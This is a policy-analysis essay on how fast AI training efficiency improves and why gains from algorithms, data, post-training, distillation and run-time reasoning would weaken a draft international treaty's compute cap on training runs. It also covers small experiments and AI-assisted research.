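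Critics objected that the results vary too much to trust. Some lines pass through only two or three models, and the slopes for different levels range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. One line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, but training did not become ten times as efficient in that week. A critic suspected that the whole result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both known for heavy spending on compute. When Scher removed them, the mean fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer number to quote.

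Three other objections would lower both figures as measures of better pretraining. Developers have learned to aim their training at popular benchmarks. Recent models also reason at length before they answer and often learn from the output of larger models, and the training count leaves out the compute used for that reasoning and for the larger models. However, someone trying to build a capable model under a cap could use all three methods.

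Scher and a critic who called the method unreliable still made similar forecasts. Scher forecast that by late September 2026 someone would roughly match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, using about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, still a thirteenfold fall in one year. On either forecast, a model trained with well over the draft treaty's compute limit would be matched within a year by one trained with well under it.

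### Magic's fiftyfold saving

In *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of around half a million dollars. A base model has gone through pretraining only. Magic compared the models' losses per byte of text on private code and recent research papers that it had kept out of its training data. Measuring loss per byte avoids the problem of tokens having different lengths.

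Magic published enough numbers to check the arithmetic. DeepSeek's model uses 48.9 billion parameters on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) was 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. Magic's run used 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 61 times less. Magic's model had the same loss as DeepSeek's on private code, did slightly worse on research papers, and did clearly better on worked solutions to mathematics problems. From curves fitted to its own runs, Magic calculates that its training needs 48 times less compute for the code, 45 times less for the papers and 127 times less for the mathematics, so "about 50" is a fair summary of the first two.

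DeepSeek's run used nearly ten times the draft treaty's compute limit, while Magic's used less than a sixth of it. Magic's run would not be banned, but it would need advance approval because it used more than 10^22 FLOP. Magic later trained a larger model with 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty would forbid. That model had a lower loss than all the open base models in the comparison.

The fiftyfold figure compares two developers in the same year, so it is weak evidence of the annual rate. Comparing Magic's smaller run with an older model gives a better estimate. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, took 2.95 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Fourteen months later, Magic's run beat it on all three tests with a nineteenth of the compute, a gain of at least 12 times a year. This rate still attributes the whole gap to progress over those fourteen months, although some of it surely existed in 2025.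 The comparison with DeepSeek also exaggerates the gain, because DeepSeek trained on roughly 675 tokens per active parameter, probably to keep the model small and cheap to run. A developer who cared only about training compute would usually choose a larger model and less text.

Models with equal loss after pretraining still differed in ability after further training. Magic gave its models a short course of reinforcement learning on mathematics and then tested them on 400 competition problems. The model that had matched DeepSeek's pretraining loss solved 31%, while the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had presumably received far more reinforcement learning, solved 65%. Magic's larger model solved 72%. The savings also depend on the subject, from 21 times for mathematics papers to 120 times for computer science papers, and Magic deliberately gave less weight to topics such as local news and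 facts about notable people. A ban on general-purpose models may offer little protection against a narrow model that writes code well.

Magic's experience supports the idea that small experiments can mislead in either direction. The company tried changes from the NanoGPT speedrun and found that many did nothing for big models. It now tests each idea on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps it only if the fitted curve suggests it will help at scale. All these tests would fit under the treaty's limit.

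### Better data or better algorithms

Magic credits its savings to tens of changes in the model, the training procedure and the data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the other changes. They paired training recipes, ranging from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025, with text collections from different years. They compared the resulting models by benchmark scores because loss on any one text would have favoured models trained on similar data.

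When Patel and Han changed data and recipes together, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate six-year gains mentioned earlier, 12 times for data (1.51 a year) and 3.7 times for recipes (1.24 a year), would give 44 and overstate the total threefold. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, but effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute.

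Patel and Han give several reasons why data might matter less in larger runs. A small model can store little of its training text, so poor text harms it a lot, while a large model can absorb the poor text along with the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times. They add that much of the work on model design kept large training runs from breaking down and was never meant to save operations. This benefit doesn't show up when comparing small runs.

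Gundlach's essay on the speedrun raises another problem, which is how to separate gains from better data and gains from better algorithms. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a small collection of text that it repeated perhaps ten times. People who later matched GPT-2's score with far fewer tokens had cleaner text, but they also had enough of it to avoid repeats and knew how much a model of that size needed. Gundlach suspects that, with the amount of text held equal, better data was worth only a factor of 2 to 4 over the period, and that the rest came from knowing how to use data. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count that knowledge as an algorithm.

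The researcher Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. According to Ho's summary, Millidge cites the shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and the very large sums developers spend on data. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that new model designs and training rules were starting to contribute more than in the previous few years.

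Gains from data and gains from algorithms both weaken a compute cap, since both let a developer do more with 10^24 FLOP. The difference matters for the rest of the treaty, because the draft also aims to restrict research into better algorithms. If Patel and Han are even roughly right, restrictions that ignored the selection and writing of training text would miss the larger source of progress. Gains from filtering are limited, because most of the collections Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages. They did not test synthetic text, which has no such obvious limit.

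### The rates side by side

Ho's best guess, in the essay of February 2026, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI does not necessarily share this estimate. Unlike the 2024 figure, it covers post-training. Epoch AI's running list, *AI software progress*, includes no later estimate of the rate. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and relies mainly on different methods whose results are all consistent with fast growth. A simple comparison gives 2 to 5 times a year. It uses OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU exam. Ho also doubts that a rate of 10 times a year could have held for long. It implies a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that.

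Two other figures are close to the old baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x from the falling price of using AI models. Neither strongly supports the baseline, because Amodei gave no derivation in the passage quoted, and the price of using a model can fall without any change in the cost of training it.

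For a cap near 10^24 FLOP, the rates of about 1.6× a year are probably too low to plan around. They come from runs at least a hundred thousand times smaller than the cap and leave out post-training. The baseline of 2.7× describes an average developer before 2024, but one very efficient developer is enough to defeat the purpose of a cap. Planners should therefore start from about 10× a year and prepare for more. The newest evidence also supports using a higher rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, though greater compute may explain part of that. None of these rates comes from a period when large training runs were banned.

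The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for training to become a hundred times as efficient. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then do what takes 10^26 FLOP today, if the rate held and applied at that scale.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, budget fixed at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 | Loss, from better methods, 2012–2023 | 17 |
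| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP, from methods and data, 2019–2025 | 10 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6, or 2.2 with better data | Training a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed standard, 2019–2026 | 10, or 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing budgets | 2.1 | Loss, mostly extrapolated from small runs, 2012–2023 | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | Loss, average developer, from methods and data, 2012–2023 | 4.7 |
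| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5 | MMLU-Pro score, average developer, 2022–2025 | 3.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest run | at least 5.7 | Smallest run by a major developer to reach a modest score, 2023–2025 | at most 2.6 |
| Ho, writing for Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | Personal best guess for all training, including post-training | 2 |
| MIRI | 16 (median) or 57 (mean) | Smallest run to reach each benchmark level, 2023–2025 | 1.7 or 1.1 |
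| Magic | not an annual rate | Savings of 45 to 127 times against DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, September 2026 | – |

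## Capability gains that the training count misses

Most of the rates in the table describe pretraining, where a better method or better text makes each operation achieve more. Developers can also improve a model through work that adds very little to its training compute or that the usual count leaves out. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took up 90 to 99% of training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this guide is becoming less reliable for three reasons. An operation spent on post-training can raise capability far more than one spent on pretraining, but both count the same. Developers also spend compute on teacher models, synthetic data and reward models, much of which is not counted under the rules. Once a model is in use, its abilities depend partly on how long it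 may think and which tools it has.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers train a model to reason by applying reinforcement learning to its long written attempts at problems. The problems usually have answers a computer can check, such as maths questions and programming tasks. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made the method famous.

OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while the company's earlier GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of school competition problems, they scored 95% and 50%. Researchers at DeepMind and Epoch estimate that o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. They think spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. It isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose history is better documented,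 made a similar jump. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such jumps into a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more pretraining compute a non-reasoning model would need to reach the same score. The estimates use a curve of score against pretraining compute, fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9 times. Across other tests, and a second comparison between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. If that held for smaller models, a reasoning model trained at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match the maths and science scores of a non-reasoning model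 trained with 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate is rough, since it uses few models and ignores other improvements made in the same period. The gain also varies by task, and reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026), reasoning models made a one-off jump on three of four measures, all concentrated in maths and programming, and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Treaty designers therefore can't simply allow for a single tenfold gain, because in subjects where answers are easy to check, the faster trend continued after the jump.

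### Thinking longer and using tools

A model that has learned to reason writes much more before it answers, and none of that computation counts toward the training total. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI compared versions with and without extended thinking, and attributes about half the capability gain to training and half to longer thinking. If the two effects multiply to a tenfold gain, each contributes a factor of about 3.

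The essay *How Well Does RL Scale* attributes more of the improvement to longer thinking. It estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than their base models, while most of their improvement needed around 30 times as much computation per answer. It also suggests that a thousandfold increase in computation per answer is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using a thousand times as much computation per answer. A company with millions of users couldn't afford that, but a small project working on one hard problem perhaps could.

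The draft treaty's definition of restricted methods leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training. They also warn that a major innovation in using run-time or fine-tuning compute could arrive with little warning.

Tools add capability without any training. A developer can connect a model to web search, or to software that lets it edit files and run programs, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objected that training thresholds miss gains made at run time, and the first reasoning models later made that objection hard to dismiss.

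### Teachers, synthetic data and reward models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student usually trains on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token the teacher would choose. The total compute includes training the teacher, running it to produce the probabilities, and training the student. Researchers at DeepMind and Epoch say current policies typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta later used its much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller ones.

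Synthetic data passes some of one model's knowledge to another through ordinary text. One model writes explanations, problems or worked solutions, and another trains on them, so the second model's developer needs no access to the first model's parameters. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text with GPT-4o took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, an unusually high share. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate such text, but the lapsed US executive order did not. The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which seems to exclude compute used to generate text beforehand.

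Reward models are separate models that grade the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. They are especially useful when there is no simple way to check an answer. To build one, a developer may generate and score millions of answers before the main model's training starts. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the usual count of training compute excludes the compute used to train and run them.

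Counting the compute used to generate training data would rarely change a model's legal status, because a quarter more compute makes little difference when thresholds are set in factors of ten. Most of what a student model gains comes from the teacher model's own training, which may have used far more compute than the student's entire training run.

### Improving a model that predates the pause

Post-training has grown quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute spent on reasoning training was increasing tenfold every three to five months. That September, it explained that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major capability gains to further increases in reinforcement learning compute. Few developers publish how they divide compute between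 training stages, but one that did offers a good test of the treaty.

In May 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, a model whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot had already published. Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning used about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, which takes the figure from Cursor's launch graphic. That share is probably not typical of companies that pretrain their own models, and it doesn't separate reinforcement learning from Cursor's other training.

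Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Cursor also used the model as its own teacher. Where the model had made a mistake, Cursor inserted a short hint, recorded the model's probabilities with the hint, and trained the model to give similar probabilities without it. The model scored 63.2% on CursorBench, a coding test, close to the 64.8% that Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

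If the pause had begun before Cursor started, all this work would have counted as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP per run. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that limit unchanged. If Kimi K2.5 took as much compute as its predecessor Kimi K2, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and this was the other 15% of the total, Cursor's share would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 170 times the limit.

A developer could still do a lot of further training on the same base model within the limit of 10^23 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters on each token. Fine-tuning on existing text takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the limit would cover roughly 520 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 because the model also has to generate each attempt, so the limit would cover about 390 billion tokens, or about a fifth of the roughly 2 trillion generated in DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement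 learning.

The table compares the limit with compute figures for Composer 2.5 and three reasoning models. The figures for those three cover only reinforcement learning and are estimates from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

| Model | Post-training compute (FLOP) | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | about 1.7 × 10^25, on the assumptions above | Banned |
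| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1 to 1.5 × 10^23 | At or just over the limit |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 | Allowed without approval |

Phi-4-reasoning used less than a thousandth of the permitted compute and still scored impressively on benchmarks. Llama-Nemotron Ultra performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and o1. Before reinforcement learning, both had trained on worked reasoning from stronger models (OpenAI's o3-mini for Phi, DeepSeek-R1 for Nemotron). Once a good reasoning model is available, other developers can copy much of its skill with very little compute. The post-training limit would therefore do little to stop people from bringing weaker models closer to the best existing ones. It is more likely to stop a project like Composer 2.5, which needed a great deal of new reinforcement learning.

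Llama-Nemotron Ultra also shows that an inspector who knew only the chip-hours of a borderline run couldn't tell whether it was legal. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the model's reinforcement learning, and the upper estimate of 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. In March 2026, Epoch AI assumed only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training on it. At those rates, the run would have used between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit.

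The draft also applies the limit to each run and has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would see the code and could refuse an obvious attempt to split one large run into several. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't have to be reported, and 16 H100s can complete a run of about that size in about a week. Several groups could take turns improving a published model, each passing it on to the next. A cumulative limit for each family of models would close this gap in the rules, but inspectors would still have to find out about the unreported runs.

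### Counting the computation behind a model

A regulator could try to close these gaps by counting more of the work that went into a model. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The second criterion matters for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

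The same test excludes material that other developers could reuse. Erben and colleagues apply it to Tülu 405B, a language model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Outside models wrote some of the answers, and another model graded them. The compute used to write and grade the answers would not be counted and, by the same logic, neither would the compute used to train those outside models. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This is sensible when estimates of total compute are themselves uncertain by about 20%, but the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would probably have fallen below that limit.

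The European Commission's broader count, set out in its guidelines of July 2025, includes synthetic data generation, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. The guidelines also count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A small distilled model can therefore be classified as general-purpose even if its own training used little compute.

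The broadest proposal would count every operation in a model's causal history. The total would include the compute used to train the base model, any model that wrote part of the training data, the teachers of those models, and so on back to a fixed date such as September 2021. Only random starting values and data that can be shown to predate the cutoff would be exempt. This would close the distillation gap completely. It would also cover the older model, since anything built on a 10^25 FLOP model would start at 10^25 FLOP, already over the treaty's limit.

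If crossing the threshold means a ban, such a rule would forbid even a hospital's tiny adjustment to any existing model above 10^24 FLOP, unless the treaty gave post-training a separate allowance, as the 10^23 FLOP limit does now. Web pages written since 2022 also contain a lot of machine-written text. If a developer trained a model on them, the compute of the largest chatbots could count toward the new model's total without the developer intending it, and neither the developer nor an inspector could reliably tell which model wrote which paragraph. Developers already complain about the EU's milder rule because much of the synthetic text they generate never reaches the final training set.

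A treaty could get much of the benefit with a simpler rule that bans deliberate training on the outputs of any model above the limit. The draft already requires runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only approved techniques, so the treaty body could leave this kind of distillation off the approved list. Enforcement would depend on tracing where the training data came from, and the rule wouldn't reach runs as small as Phi-4-reasoning's. A full causal count would cover those runs in principle, but it would still count all operations as equally useful and leave out thinking time and tools. The DeepMind and Epoch writers suggest supplementing compute counts with capability tests and with rules for whole organisations or particular uses, partly because they doubt that updating the threshold would be enough.

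## Whether algorithms keep improving once large training runs stop

The rates of algorithmic progress measured so far come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may not hold during a pause. The argument that algorithms would keep improving depends on three claims: that researchers can find most improvements in small experiments, that those experiments would stay legal or at least go unnoticed, and that methods that work in small runs also work in runs near the limit.

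### How small the experiments were

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used for all the experiments in the original paper and noted how fast the chips were. The table gives six of the innovations, with chip speed converted to H100s.

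| Innovation | What it does | Total operations (FLOP) | Chips, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | no figure |
| Transformer | Handles all the tokens of a passage at once | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
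| FlashAttention | Arranges part of the arithmetic to run faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | negligible | 50 |

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 could have been developed even if regulators had capped total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2. About half could also have been developed under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states either.

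The draft treaty is looser than the caps Barnett tested. Its thresholds apply to each run separately, while Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in a paper. The entire Transformer project used 1/250 of the compute the draft allows a single run without approval. Eight H100s at half their top speed could repeat the project in under an hour and a half.

Barnett acknowledges that the catalogue leaves out a lot of computation. Papers report successful experiments but seldom the failed attempts or the later tests at larger scale. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little to include. The totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though researchers with less compute would presumably have wasted less of it.

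Counting innovations also doesn't measure how much each one was worth. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations to develop, and many of those nine only save time on the chips, so they don't weaken a cap on operations. The half that fits under the GPT-2 cap presumably includes all nine. Without them, about a third of the remaining innovations would fit. Some of these are minor too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the combined gain from five well-known improvements, including one way of using RMSNorm, at less than 1.5 times. However, the Transformer was among the innovations that took the least compute to develop, and it is probably the most valuable in the catalogue.

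Experiments have also been getting bigger. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the compute used in development rose 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop, and a cap could start to slow this work. But researchers may have run larger experiments because they had the chips. Magic says it worked on efficiency because, without 100,000 chips, it had no other route to a competitive model. Barnett likewise expects scarce compute to push researchers towards smaller experiments and methods that suit smaller training runs.

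### Whether anyone could stop the small experiments

The easiest claim to defend is that small experiments would continue during a pause, because the draft treaty's compute limits don't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP or clusters of up to 16 H100s. The draft also restricts some research by law, but the compute limits would not enforce that restriction.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s worldwide, and calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices. They could complete an experiment the size of GPT-2's training run, around 10^21 FLOP, every day and a half, or roughly 250 in a year. A university department or a small company that wanted to break the rules could afford them.

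### Whether the results carry over to larger runs

Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher cites a 2025 conversation in which Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer describe this, and Magic had the same problem with tricks from the NanoGPT speedrun. Small experiments can also understate the value of good ideas. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the largest historical gains grew with scale and looked modest in small runs. A researcher with eight chips would therefore keep some ideas that fail at scale and discard some that would have worked.

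This makes research less efficient but doesn't prevent discovery. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish between the scale at which a method helps most and the scale at which somebody discovers it. They say mixture-of-experts models mainly help in runs above 10^23 FLOP, but the idea had already proved useful in much smaller models. The Transformer's advantage was immediately visible on the right test. In the original paper, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP translated English into German better than a combination of rival models that had used 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. On English to French, a larger Transformer roughly matched a combination of models that had used 52 times its compute.

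A cap also reduces how far developers have to extrapolate from small experiments. A developer who planned to train at 10^26 FLOP would have to extrapolate 100,000-fold from an experiment of 10^21 FLOP. Under the draft treaty, the largest legal run is 10^24 FLOP, only 1,000 times the size of that experiment. Developers could also test ideas in approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, unless inspectors refused to let them use new methods. A method that helps only above 10^24 FLOP would be hard to discover, but developers who obeyed the cap would have no use for it.

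### Compute as the limiting input

Some economists think compute matters more to research than Barnett's catalogue suggests. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) × E^λ.

A is the factor by which algorithms multiply training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so if compute for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast.

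Whitfill and colleagues estimate past algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. Suppose a pause froze experimental compute at its current level. Solving their equation with constant E gives

A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β),

where A starts at 1, t is the number of years since the freeze and g is the initial growth rate, which is 1.25 for a gain of 3.5 times a year. If β is 1, algorithms become about 7 times as efficient in five years. If β is 0.5, they become 17 times as efficient. At the old rate they would have become 525 times as efficient, so in this model a freeze on experimental compute slows progress enormously without stopping it.

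The evidence for the model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked how training compute affects an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizon rose with compute along similar lines, as the model predicts. But the check covers only how training compute affects a finished AI model, so the result would be the same if human ingenuity drove all algorithmic progress. They say they assumed compute was the bottleneck, partly for simplicity. In an appendix, they add researchers as a second input, which lets progress continue with constant compute as long as research labour grows.

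Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. An elasticity above 1 means that more researchers can make up for scarce compute, while one near 0 means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more compute.

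Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured research compute. When they counted operations, the elasticity was 2.58. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was -0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the frontier became more expensive as frontier models grew. It isn't clear from the data which measure is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

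The pessimistic version offers little reassurance about a treaty, because it assumes researchers are limited by the ratio of research compute to the compute of a frontier training run, and a cap raises that ratio. If the largest legal run falls from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP and a company keeps its research chips, it can run a hundred times as many full-size experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that limited compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration in software if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier runs. Under a cap, frontier runs can't grow, so experiments wouldn't have to either. Both this finding and the model of Whitfill and colleagues support limiting the total supply of research chips, but neither gives much reason to expect that a limit on each run would slow algorithmic progress.

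Recent frontier models have also relied less on huge runs than many outsiders assumed. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. His figure covers single training runs, so Anthropic may still have used a lot of compute on experiments.

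### AI systems that do the research

The historical rates of algorithmic progress mostly reflect research done by people. AI models have begun to contribute to this research, and a cap on training would not stop developers from using the models they already have.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with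 clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

METR measured progress in capability, which could come from sources other than more efficient training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, who writes as Tenobrus, as saying that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration. Those are the gains that weaken a cap. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. It also reports Anthropic's warning that companies held at a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better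 ways to train.

A pause would free the chips that large training runs had occupied, and developers could use them to run more copies of existing models to do research. But a pause would also make it harder to build models that are better at research. Without a pause, each generation of models helps to train a stronger one. Under the draft treaty, any new generation would have to come from a training run below 10^24 FLOP, or from post-training below 10^23 FLOP. Existing models might therefore double the speed of research only once.

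How much this matters depends on what else is scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats human labour, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate bottlenecks, so a large supply of one may achieve little without the others. The review of software acceleration cites estimates for three subfields of AI in which each doubling of research effort produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings in efficiency. Progress speeds up when this figure is above 1, because better algorithms let the same chips do enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This assumes that experiments do not run short of compute.

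Scher and colleagues wanted a halt to begin before AI systems could do much AI research, and warned that once they could, governments would also have to control how people run models. AI systems may already have reached that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is roughly twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing only that it might cross the threshold imminently. The company also has three unreleased models, according to 机器之心, and the latest scores well above its best public one. A pause that started now would leave those models in place.

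### The case for limiting research as well

If a cap leaves most research tools untouched, a treaty meant to stop capabilities from advancing has to restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception.

Steady algorithmic progress is the most predictable danger. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster inspectors need to worry about shrinks just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years to offer the same protection. Eventually the treaty would have to cover ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

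Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body could foresee steady gains and lower its limits in time, but it might have no warning of a jump.

Their remaining worry is that somebody will find a way to build AI without deep learning, the use of large trained networks that underlies today's models. Such a method might need so much less compute that no limit on chips or operations would contain it. There is little evidence about how likely this is. The worry supports a wider ban than the other two arguments do, because the relevant research might look nothing like work on language models.

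The draft would restrict research that advances general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training across scattered chips. It would exempt narrow applications. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the state of the art, so governments could focus on a small group.

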